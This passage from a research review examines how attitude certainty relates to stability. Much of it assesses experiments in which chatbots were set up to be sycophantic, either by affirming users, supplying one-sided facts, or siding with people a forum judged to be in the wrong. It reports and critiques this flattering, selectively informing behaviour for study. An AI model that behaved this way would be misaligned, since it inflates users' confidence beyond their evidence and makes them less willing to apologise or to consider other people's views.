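The fall suggests that much of certainty's predictive power comes from things that go with it. But the fall could also make certainty look too weak if, for example, being sure of a view leads people to consider it more important. Another problem is that attitudes averaged 6.1 out of 7, so many people had little room to move up the scale. The favourability of people's attitudes correlated with stability at .49, more closely than any of the eight predictors did, but the combined analysis of stability did not adjust for it.

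#### Mixed feelings

Certainty may keep some views steady and not others. Luttrell and colleagues used a telephone survey that asked registered voters in Florida whether they were pro-choice or pro-life, first in early 1999 and again that June. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 75% gave the same answer and 41 switched sides. Certainty had no significant overall effect on who changed.

Among people with few mixed feelings about abortion, each extra point of certainty on a five-point scale cut the odds of a different answer by about 31% (95% confidence interval: 5% to 49%). Among people with very mixed feelings, certainty made no significant difference. But in three earlier studies by the same researchers, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, students with mixed views changed more if they were surer.

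Luttrell and colleagues suggest that certainty makes people trust whatever reactions come to mind. A voter with mixed feelings might think mainly of women's freedom in February and of unborn children in June. If she trusts her thoughts both times, she will confidently give two different answers. A voter whose thoughts all point the same way will give the same answer twice. The survey asked only one question about abortion each time, so it cannot show how many people who changed their answers had changed their minds.

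### How certainty could predict stability without causing it

Koriat and Adiv offer an explanation in which certainty does not keep a view stable. They propose that a person has a large store of considerations for and against a position, and that only a few come to mind each time someone asks about it. She gives the answer that most of those few support, and her certainty reflects how well they agree, much as a pollster is more confident when nearly everyone in a small sample says the same thing. In the full model, she draws up to seven considerations and stops early if three in a row support the same answer.

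A simpler version, with invented numbers and exactly three considerations each time, shows how this connects certainty with stability. Suppose 90% of the considerations in one student's store count against a new exam, while only 60% of those in another student's store do.

| | 90% of considerations against | 60% of considerations against |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three agree, so that she feels sure | 73% | 28% |
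| Chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions | 95% | 54% |

If a university has equal numbers of each kind of student, 86% of those whose three considerations agreed on Monday will give the same answer a month later, compared with 62% of those whose considerations were split. A survey would find that more certain students were more likely to repeat their answer, even though their certainty on Monday has no effect on the later answer. That answer depends only on the three considerations that come to mind when they are asked again.

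The model also predicts that people will feel less sure when they give an answer that isn't their usual one. If 70% of a person's considerations point one way, a sample of seven has a 33% chance of containing at least six on that side. It has only a 0.4% chance of containing at least six on the other side, so the person will rarely give the less common answer with much confidence.

Koriat and Adiv tested this with 41 psychology students in Israel. The students answered yes or no to the same 50 controversial topics, such as the death penalty, seven times over two consecutive days, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Confidence averaged 79 on topics where a student always gave the same answer and 57 on topics where the student's answer varied. When answers varied, confidence averaged 60 for the student's usual answer and 45 for the other answer.

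Certainty could still have caused some of this pattern, as Koriat and Adiv acknowledge. A student who is unsure of an answer may be more likely to change it next time, so she would give the answers she is unsure of less often.

It is harder to explain in that way another of Koriat and Adiv's findings, that students were surer and answered faster when they gave the most common answer, although nobody had told them what the others said. Koriat and Adiv attribute this to people drawing on many of the same considerations. But the students may have already known which views were unpopular. In 2003, Bassili found that people were slower to express minority views, and attributed this to social inhibition. In either case, a survey showing that people in the majority are surer does not show that they became surer by learning that others agreed.

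Stability could also increase certainty. Luttrell and colleagues, citing work by Petrocelli and others (2010), suggest that people may grow more certain of an attitude as it stays the same. Some people may also have more stable attitudes in general. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* reports that an 11-item questionnaire can predict whose attitudes will be more stable across several unrelated topics. If such people also tend to feel more certain, certainty and stability would be correlated in a survey even if neither affected the other.

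Koriat and Adiv's account probably doesn't explain all certainty. If certainty only reflected how well a person's considerations agree, people with mixed feelings should seldom be sure. But in the Florida survey, certainty and mixed feelings correlated at only −.34, and Luttrell and colleagues point out that someone who has weighed both sides can be confident that both have merit. The account also assumes that people construct their answer each time somebody asks, but Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them.

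If the account is even partly right, however, the source of a person's extra certainty should affect how long her view lasts. A false report that most students oppose the exam adds at most one consideration to those she already has. A chatbot that gives her twenty true arguments against the exam, and none for it, changes the overall balance of her considerations. She would then be more certain and more likely to give the same answer when retested, even though the full evidence did not support her confidence.

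### Experiments that try to change certainty

Experimenters can raise certainty without changing the things that usually accompany it. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports that doing this made one-sided attitudes stronger and mixed ones weaker. This result counts against the crystallisation account, which holds that certainty makes any attitude more durable. It fits the amplification account, which holds that certainty strengthens whatever effects an attitude would have had anyway.

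In *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*, Tormala and Clarkson (2009) report the same pattern for behaviour. Raising certainty made one-sided attitudes predict people's actions better and mixed attitudes predict them worse.

Because the researchers changed people's certainty, these experiments provide better evidence that certainty itself has effects than the surveys do. The results also fit the surveys by Luttrell and colleagues, which only measured certainty. But resisting an argument is different from giving the same answer after a month without one. A person could hold firm in a debate and still forget by the following week why she felt so strongly.

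A cue that raises certainty can also affect persuasion in other ways. DeAngelis raises this objection to the fourth experiment by Petrocelli and colleagues, in which people who believed that most students shared their view were harder to persuade. These people had also, in effect, learned that the next message they read argued for a view held by a minority, and such messages tend to be less persuasive. They may have resisted it for that reason rather than because they were more certain.

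#### An attempt to raise certainty by thinking

DeAngelis tried to avoid this problem by having students think about an issue. 199 Michigan State University students spent seven minutes writing about either a proposed rise in tuition fees or an unrelated topic. All then rated their attitude to the rise and how certain they were. At least a week later, 160 returned, and some read a message in favour of the rise before giving their attitudes again.

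Students who did the thinking task were no more certain than the other group, averaging 5.09 out of 7 compared with 5.26. The instructions had asked them to list both advantages and disadvantages, and DeAngelis suggests that having mixed thoughts may have kept their certainty down. The experiment therefore could not show the effects of raising certainty.

DeAngelis could still test whether students who were surer to begin with changed their attitudes less. The size of the change was not significantly smaller for these students, and certainty did not significantly alter the effect of the message. But each extra point of certainty was associated with 49% lower odds of any change, which DeAngelis takes as some evidence that surer attitudes are more stable.

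The pattern may owe as much to extreme opposition as to certainty. Attitudes to the fee rise averaged 2.03 on a seven-point scale, the most common score was 1, and the students most opposed to the rise also tended to be the most certain. Students counted as unchanged only if their average across five questions was exactly the same both times, and 81% did not meet that standard. Students who mark 1 for every question both times meet it most easily.

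#### Strong-looking attitudes that collapse

Extreme attitudes can be fragile. After a hard choice between two similar products, people often like the one they chose more than they did before. The usual explanation is dissonance reduction, in which people relieve their discomfort about a choice by persuading themselves that they chose well. Litt and Tormala (2010), in *Fragile Enhancement of Attitudes and Intentions Following Difficult Decisions*, tested how well this extra liking holds up.

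In three experiments, participants made an easy or a difficult choice between products, rated the one they had chosen, and then read a negative customer review of it. Those who had made a difficult choice liked their product more at first but lost that liking more easily after the review. The effect was larger when people were more involved in the choice. In *Consumer remorse (2010)*, a news release about the research, Litt and Tormala describe such attitudes as "appearing strong but actually quite vulnerable to collapse".

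Litt and Tormala's experiments show that something can make an attitude look stronger while making it easier to overturn. They do not show that inflated *certainty* is fragile, because they varied the difficulty of the choice and measured liking. A shopper who never sees a bad review might keep giving the product top ratings, and a researcher who only asked her to rate it again would not learn how easily she could change her mind.

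### How long anyone has followed raised certainty

Researchers have followed people's natural certainty for months, but they have mostly followed certainty that they raised themselves for minutes.

| Study | Where the certainty came from | Time to the last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tormala and Petty | Belief that they had resisted a strong attack | About 15 minutes | More resistance to a second message |
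| Petrocelli and colleagues | Invented agreement from other students | Same session | More resistance to a message |
| Koriat and Adiv | Answering the same questions seven times | Two days | Average confidence rose from 76.4 to 77.9 out of 100 |
| DeAngelis | Seven minutes of thinking | Usually one to two weeks | The thinking did not raise certainty |
| Bassili | Already present | About two weeks | Surer people gave steadier answers |
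| Conner and colleagues | Already present | One month | Surer people had steadier attitudes |
| Luttrell and colleagues | Already present | About four months | Surer people were steadier only if their feelings were not very mixed |

The longer studies in the table therefore do not show how long the effect of a false poll or a misleading label lasts. Someone who has been sure of her view on abortion for twenty years may have friends, habits and arguments that support it, while a student who ten minutes ago became surer of her view of an exam has no more of these than she had before.

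The usefulness of a retest depends on how long the extra certainty lasts. In the earlier calculation, a retest was nearly useless for detecting opinions stabilized by a false poll, but that result depends on the poll still stabilizing them a month later. If the poll's effect wears off within days, the retest works as well as it does for any other casual opinion.

The retest could work even better than usual with mixed opinions. If amplification makes them change more, so that only half last the month, a steady answer would raise the probability that an opinion is considered from 50% to 64% on the same invented figures, compared with 60% for ordinary casual opinions. No experiment in the table shows which of these cases is most realistic.

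Certainty could also have effects that outlast it. While she feels sure, the student might sign a petition against the exam, argue with a friend who favours it, or read only articles that criticise it. A month later, she may have forgotten the poll and feel no surer than she did at first, but her signature and her new arguments could still keep her opinion steady. Asking her again how certain she is would show whether the feeling had lasted, but the researcher would also need a comparison group that never saw the poll to detect these other effects.

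### Three weeks of conversations with a chatbot

One study of AI sycophancy, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did measure certainty repeatedly over several weeks. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to talk with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no conversations. All three chatbots used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The sycophantic version supported users' views, the neutral version gave several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version offered counterarguments.

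People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, they rated how certain they were of their perspective. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks.

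This is some evidence against the idea that each flattering conversation makes people a little surer than the last. But the chatbots may still have changed certainty. The sycophantic and neutral versions may both have raised it, as two versions with different behavior did in the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, or the challenging version may have lowered it. A comparison with the people who had no conversations could not settle this, because that group completed only the surveys at the start and end of the study.

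The flat trend is also weak evidence about how long certainty lasts, because participants chose a topic for each session from a list of 16. Someone might discuss a friendship on Monday and her sleep on Wednesday, and Wednesday's rating would not show whether she was still certain about the friendship. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not return to a decision and reinforce it, as a chatbot with memory might.

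People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used either of the other two chatbots. The gap between their inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was also smaller than in the neutral group. Feeling understood statistically accounted for much of this second difference, but increased certainty did not. A chatbot may therefore influence what people do next without making them report more certainty than a neutral one would.

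The same researchers also had 391 people discuss a personal situation once, with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. People rated the sycophantic one 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving them certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about their next steps. But they were rating the chatbot's support, and someone can find a chatbot reassuring without becoming surer that her decision is right.

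To find out how long a chatbot's effect on certainty lasts, researchers would have to ask people about the same decision again later, both what they now think and how sure they are. Studies of AI persuasion also need both questions, since someone can keep agreeing with a chatbot while becoming less sure.

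## Chatbot experiments on political views and personal conflicts

After a short political conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people tend to be surer of their views, mostly because the chatbot gives them facts that favour their side. Its praise seems to matter much less. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) found this in three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models.

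### Gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions. Others discussed it with a sycophantic version, which researchers had told to affirm the participant's view, or a disagreeable version, told to question it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty of that attitude, before and after the conversation.

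Several of the earlier laboratory experiments compared two groups only afterwards, so it was unclear whether one group had become surer or the other less sure. The control group and the ratings taken before the conversation make this easier to tell. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68 points, while the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty, but Iyer gives a figure only for extremity.

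A rise of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is small, but it followed one brief conversation about an issue that Americans have argued over for decades. People might move further on a question that is new to them, such as whether their university should introduce a new exam.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. The first experiment therefore shows the effect a chatbot can have when it is told to agree, but gives little evidence that ordinary GPT-4o made people more extreme about gun control.

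The second experiment used the same kinds of chatbot with 1,019 participants, a newer model (GPT-5) and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In each experiment, the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even. A sycophantic chatbot pushes supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so the average opinion in a balanced sample could stay the same while both sides became more extreme, as in Batista and Griffiths's derivation. The researchers therefore needed to measure how far each person was from neutral.

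Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though the researchers had instructed both to take a side. In this way, participants resembled the unsuspecting user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

### Facts without validation, and validation without facts

A sycophantic chatbot usually agrees with the user, praises her thinking and adds points in her favour at the same time. If she becomes more certain, any of these could be the reason.

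Rathje and colleagues' third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers dropped the unmodified chatbot and used two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots. One version gave facts about the topic, and the other only validated the participant or disagreed with them.

| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Affirms her view and gives facts that support it | Affirms her view and gives no facts |
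| Disagreeable | Challenges her view and gives facts against it | Challenges her view and gives no facts |

When both chatbots gave facts, participants who talked with the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked with the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when neither chatbot gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

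The chatbot that only validated participants left them no surer than the one that only disagreed, which suggests that praise alone does not make people surer. Judging by the enjoyment result, participants noticed the validation and liked it, so it was not simply too faint to have an effect.

The result also helps to rule out a general feeling of being well informed as the explanation. In the laboratory, people became surer when they believed they had thought about an issue thoroughly, and a conversation full of facts could easily give them that impression. But the two fact-giving chatbots had different effects, depending on which side their facts supported.

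However, Iyer describes a comparison between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, so part of the gap between the fact-giving versions may come from the disagreeable one making people more moderate. Similarly, the two chatbots without facts could both have made people a little surer, one by agreeing with them and the other by disagreeing without offering evidence. The two groups would then show no gap, even though validation had made people surer.

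The experiment could also have missed a small effect of praise. If the researchers divided participants evenly among four or five groups, each group had about 240 to 300 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations but often miss one of 0.1. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would make the comparison more sensitive, though probably not enough to rule out a slight effect.

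Praise from a chatbot may also do little to raise certainty on political topics. Someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has little reason to care that a chatbot approves. By contrast, Petrocelli and colleagues' invented survey concerned a new policy and the views of most students. One chatbot's approval is a much weaker sign of being right than the agreement of most students, particularly if the chatbot approves of everyone, so participants who ignored it were reasoning well.

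Flattery might still affect certainty more slowly. In the same experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A person who thinks more highly of her intelligence has a reason, though a poor one, to trust all her opinions more, including ones the chatbot never discussed. One short conversation about immigration probably wouldn't reveal this effect.

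### Why one-sided facts are different from a false poll

People who hear true facts about a policy gain evidence they can check, repeat and use to answer objections, while an invented poll gives them no evidence about the policy itself. The fact-giving conversations changed the evidence behind people's beliefs, so the extra certainty was not a pure case of confidence rising while the reasons stayed the same.

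The problem is the conclusion a user draws from the findings as a whole. Suppose researchers have made ten sound, equally important findings about a gun law. A user knows that six point one way and four the other, but has no idea which way the six point, so she is 50% sure that most favour the law. She tells a chatbot that she supports the law, and it gives her four findings, all favourable.

If the chatbot had picked four of the ten findings at random, all four would have been favourable about 7% of the time when six of the ten were favourable, and about 0.5% of the time when only four were. That result is 15 times as likely in the first case, so a user who assumed the choice was random should become 94% sure that most of the evidence favours the law.

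A sycophantic chatbot would have given her four favourable findings whether or not the balance of the evidence favoured the law. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should still be only 50% sure that it does. An opponent of the law who asked the same chatbot could receive four true findings against it and become 94% sure of the opposite.

The facts are therefore selected evidence, even if they are all true. If she learns something important that she had never considered, some of the gain in certainty is warranted. The rest is manufactured, because she has treated facts chosen to suit her as a fair sample.

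Participants who saw an invented poll need a different correction from those whose chatbot chose its facts to please them. Admitting that the poll was invented removes all the evidence it seemed to provide. The chatbot's facts remain true, and participants still remember them after researchers admit how they were chosen. These participants also need the findings that the chatbot left out, or at least some idea of how many there are.

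More information can raise certainty without making people more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary AI conversations made people's choices less polarised while raising their certainty by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with no correct answer.

### Being "in the right" in a quarrel

In personal conflicts, unlike political issues, the user is often the chatbot's only source. Someone who asks whether she was right to leave a friend's wedding early also chooses what to tell the chatbot about the friend. If it agrees with her, its agreement depends heavily on her account, so it adds little independent evidence that she was right.

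*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged the person they were imagining themselves as to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants, who did not know about the vote, read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person.

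In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for conflicts that had fairly low stakes and were ambiguous, so that people's beliefs could change. They set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, or to disapprove of them.

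Everyone then rated how much they had been "in the right" on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Disapproving reply | Affirming reply | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflicts, tone varied (804 people) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 62% |
| Imagined conflicts, source label varied (801 people) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 43% |
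| Real conflicts, live chat (800 people) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 25% |

The effect was smallest in the live chats, where people discussed their own conflicts. They knew far more about these conflicts than the chatbot did and had probably already formed a view. Participants who imagined a conflict had only a short description, so the chatbot's reply made up a larger share of what they knew. Even so, a single live conversation shifted people's answers to a question about their own behaviour by about one point (95% confidence interval: 0.81 to 1.26).

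#### A change of mind or a rise in certainty?

Cheng and colleagues describe this result as greater conviction, but their scale mainly measures the attitude itself. In the imagined conflicts, the average ratings after disapproving and affirming replies were on opposite sides of the midpoint. Someone who marks 3 after a disapproving reply thinks she was more wrong than right, and someone who marks 5 after an affirming reply thinks she was more right than wrong, but both could be equally sure of their ratings.

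Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts were not asked separately about certainty. The results are therefore good evidence that an affirming chatbot changes how people judge their own conduct, but only indirect evidence that it makes them surer of a judgment they already held. The political experiments fit the question better because Rathje and colleagues asked about certainty as well as agreement.

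It is also unclear how much of the gap came from affirmation, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They left one out partly because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The affirming reply may have persuaded people that they had behaved well, or people may have thought so already and the disapproving reply may have made them doubt it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral chatbot, because actively affirming users and actively challenging them might each have an effect. Users of its sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. If the same is true for personal conflicts, much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' results could come from disapproval, though both chatbots may have raised certainty.

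#### Apologies

People who received affirming replies were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. On the seven-point scale, their willingness was lower by 1.45 points (roughly 28%) and 1.03 points (roughly 21%) in the two imagined-conflict experiments, and by 0.49 points (roughly 10%) in the live chats. After the live chats, the affirmed group still averaged about 4.4, slightly on the willing side of the midpoint.

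Similarly, in letters that participants wrote to the other person, about 75% of people in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition. Writing a letter is closer to a real action than ticking a box, but nobody sent the letters, and Cheng and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory.

For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives at least a rough standard for judging whether people were mistaken in refusing to apologise. There is no such standard for the real conflicts because nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

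A chatbot's approval is weak evidence that a user is in the right. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed the user in 51% of posts where the forum had found the user at fault. If the forum's verdicts are correct, then even if the models affirmed every user who was in the right, approval would be only about twice as likely for someone in the right as for someone in the wrong. It should therefore raise a user's confidence from 50% to 66% at most.

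### Warmth, human labels and missing perspectives

In the first imagined-conflict experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, either alone or in combination with affirmation. Just making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not solve the problem.

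The source label made no significant difference to how much the replies swayed these judgments either. In the second experiment, participants read identical replies, but some believed a person had written them and others believed an AI system had. Those who believed a person had written them still trusted the writer more and rated the replies more highly.

This is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to the reasons in the text, which were the same regardless of the stated author. We would also expect it if people accepted a clear verdict from almost anyone. Unlike Rathje and colleagues, who separated out the facts, Cheng and colleagues did not separate the verdict from the reasons, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

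Affirming replies had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. These participants may have given the replies more weight because they thought them impartial. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not vary it, so participants may instead have considered the adviser objective because they found its replies convincing.

Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In a quarrel, this omission has much the same effect as leaving out half the findings on a gun law. If the chatbot explains only why a user's decision made sense, she may conclude that there was little to say for her friend's side.

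### Agreement and flattery

People who read chatbot conversations can tell agreement from flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate how the chatbot behaved. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The three were related but distinct, with correlations from .27 to .62 in the study that established the scale.

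In the later studies, Rehani and colleagues used conversations in which researchers had told the chatbot either to agree with and flatter users or to challenge them. The sycophantic versions scored higher on all three measures. A general instruction to be sycophantic therefore changes both agreement and flattery, and researchers who rely on it can't tell which one made people more certain.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the effects of agreement and compliments in an experiment with 224 people. Each person discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. The chatbot's tone was also either complimentary or neutral, making four combinations. For example, a neutral chatbot that shifted its position would come to share a user's worries about safety without calling them thoughtful.

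Shifting towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effects when it was complimentary. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought but suspect a motive when they see several together.

Their main outcome was trust in the chatbot, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about certainty. With about 56 people in each group, the size of the interaction is also uncertain. But people who trust a source more will usually give its facts more weight. If so, heavy flattery could protect users by making them suspicious, and the chatbot most likely to inflate their certainty would be one that agrees in a level tone and offers evidence that looks good. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user likewise disregarded the chatbot when sycophancy became too frequent to miss.

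However, the chatbot's position in this experiment affected which considerations users heard, as well as whether they felt that someone agreed with them. The chatbot that kept a balanced view mentioned both benefits and risks, while one that shifted towards a worried user could concentrate on the risks.

### Arguments, selection and cues

The results look more consistent when arranged by what the chatbot gave people to reason with.

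| What the chatbot supplied | Where researchers tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information, with no instruction to agree | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Less polarised choices and slightly more certainty |
| A challenge to the user's view | Rathje and colleagues | Less extreme and less certain attitudes |
| Facts selected to fit the user's view | Rathje and colleagues | More extreme attitudes than after facts against it; also the main source of extra certainty |
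| Approval with reasons that tended to omit the other person | Cheng and colleagues | People felt more in the right and less willing to apologise |
| Validation without facts | Rathje and colleagues | More enjoyment, but no more extremity than after disagreement without facts |
| A warm tone or a human label | Cheng and colleagues | No significant effect on how right people felt |
| Compliments | Sun and Wang | More or less trust, depending on whether the chatbot also shifted its opinion |

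In the chatbot experiments, people's views changed most clearly when the conversation gave them different considerations to weigh. When researchers tested a cue on its own, it affected people's enjoyment or trust more than it affected their views. In the laboratory studies, by contrast, labels, invented polls and false feedback raised certainty without any new argument.

The two sets of results are compatible. Psychologists designed the laboratory cues to give people specific feedback on whether they were right, such as telling a person she had defeated the university's best arguments. "What a thoughtful perspective" is much less specific, and people may rightly discount it from a chatbot that seems to praise everybody. A chatbot might have a larger effect if it told users they had just beaten the strongest case against their views.

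The disagreeable chatbots also presented one-sided facts. A user who already knew the case for her own view would still have heard more of both sides, so her lower certainty may have been a correction. But for a user who started out unsure and knew little about the issue, the same facts could have been as misleading as flattering ones.

### Which laboratory routes these experiments test

Agreement has been tested the most directly. The chatbot that validated people without giving facts seems to have added little certainty, but it expressed only its own agreement. The effect may be different when a chatbot says that many other people agree. Sun and Wang illustrate sycophancy with a reply that tells a critic of self-driving cars that "Many people share your well-founded concerns", then praises her insight and lists some faults of the technology. To isolate the effect of consensus, an experiment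 would have to use only the first part of that reply.

The disagreeable chatbots attacked people's views, but the experiment did not test Tormala and Petty's account of resistance. That account concerns people who believe they have resisted persuasion, whereas Rathje and colleagues report an average for everyone who faced the chatbot, including those it persuaded. Participants also considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased, so they may have taken little credit for resisting them. A closer test would describe the same chatbot arguments as strong to some participants and weak to others, then compare how certain the people who kept their views were.

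In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, people could restate their side of the quarrel over eight turns. The affirming and disapproving groups both had eight turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference between them. Repeating their side could have made both groups clearer about what they thought, but a rating of how far they were in the right would not detect this.

The fact-giving chatbots made arguments easy to find, and ease is the last of Tormala's four sources. In Haddock and colleagues' experiment, though, people had to think of the arguments themselves, and coming up with seven was hard. A chatbot can supply seven as easily as three, so a user who relies on it may never reach the point where she struggles to think of more.

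## Chatbot experiments with answers that can be checked

Because researchers know the right answer to a logic puzzle or a tax calculation, they can tell whether people are too sure of their answers. If a hundred people are each 80% sure but only 50 are right, the group is overconfident, whatever made them so sure. Researchers can't easily make this check when a chatbot makes someone surer that her country should admit fewer immigrants.

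### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory of sycophantic examples with a game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each of their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied a second sequence and later a third, and participants guessed and rated again after each one. The rule required only that all three numbers be even.

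If a participant first guesses that the numbers go up by two, what she learns next depends on how her chatbot chooses its sequences. In the table, 8-10-12 and 2-8-14 are Batista and Griffiths's examples, and the rest are invented.

| Chatbot | Second sequence | Her second guess | Third sequence | Her final guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming: picks sequences that fit her guess | 8-10-12 | Numbers going up by two | 20-22-24 | Numbers going up by two |
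| Disconfirming: picks sequences that break her guess | 2-8-14 | Numbers going up in equal steps | 4-6-20 | Even numbers in rising order |
| Random: ignores her guess | 48-6-22 | Even numbers | 10-84-36 | Even numbers |

With the confirming chatbot, she never sees anything that conflicts with her first guess. The disconfirming chatbot refutes each guess in turn, but the game ends before she runs out of wrong ones. A random sequence such as 48-6-22 can refute several guesses at once, since its numbers don't go up by two, in equal steps, or at all.

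Two other groups used chatbots with no instructions about which sequences to choose. One group used ordinary GPT-5.1, which simply ran the game, and the other used an agreeable version that praised participants' thinking.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
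| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the agreeable group, 11.8% of people found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have made people worse at the game than the unmodified chatbot did. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts matter more than validation.

#### How far confidence departed from accuracy

The random group's confidence fell by 56.8 points, so its members must have started at least 57% sure on average. If the other groups started out about equally sure, as random assignment should ensure, the confirming group finished at least 66% sure, although only 8% were right. The unmodified group finished at least 62% sure, and 6% were right. The random group, which lost the most confidence, finished at most 43% sure, and about 30% were right, so its confidence was closest to its accuracy.

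People who found the rule could also lose a lot of confidence. In the disconfirming group, confidence fell by 20.6 points overall but by 15.8 points among those who failed to find the rule. These averages imply that the 14 or so people who found it lost roughly 50 points. They had just seen their earlier guesses fail and may have expected the next one to fail too. A researcher who took rising confidence as a sign of learning would have ranked the random chatbot last.

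Participants rated whatever guess they currently held, so these changes don't always measure confidence in one belief. Someone who was 70% sure of "up by two" and then 30% sure of "even numbers" counts as having lost 40 points, although she may be certain that her first guess was wrong. People in the confirming group had little reason to change their guess, so their rise in confidence is probably closer to a true gain in certainty about one belief.

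The participants were more cautious than the simulated users in the theory. If the sequences were drawn at random from the even numbers up to 100, fewer than 1 in 2,000 would go up by two. Someone who trusted the chatbot to pick at random should therefore have become almost certain of "up by two" after seeing 8-10-12. The average rise of 9.5 points suggests that many participants either suspected that the example was not random or didn't think about how the chatbot had chosen it.

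#### Which differences hold up

The gap between the random and unmodified chatbots is large, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. The evidence that disconfirming examples help people find the rule is weaker. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups could be due to chance (p = .14), and the unmodified group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group only on a one-sided test.

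Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the unmodified chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one. The two had similar results, but the experiment can't show that they had the same effect, because the margins for equivalence were too wide. Batista and Griffiths counted discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate. Their margin for confidence, 11.3 points, was about twice the rise in confidence in the unmodified group.

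About 16% of the random group dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. People who found the random sequences baffling may have been the most likely to drop out, which would make that group look better at the game than it was. But even if 16% also left before their final guess and all of them would have guessed wrong, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot. And if everyone who left had become 40 points more confident, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 41 points.

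It is harder to know how far the result applies outside the game. Participants typically spent about five minutes on the study and had no long-standing attachment to a rule about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths suggest that strong political or social beliefs might be harder to shift, but that chatbots might also be even more reluctant to challenge them.

Participants in this version of the game also couldn't test their own sequences. In Wason's original, someone who suspected "up by two" could try 3-5-7. Real chatbot users can also ask questions to test their guesses, but most of Wason's participants proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, so the freedom to ask may help less than expected.

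### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

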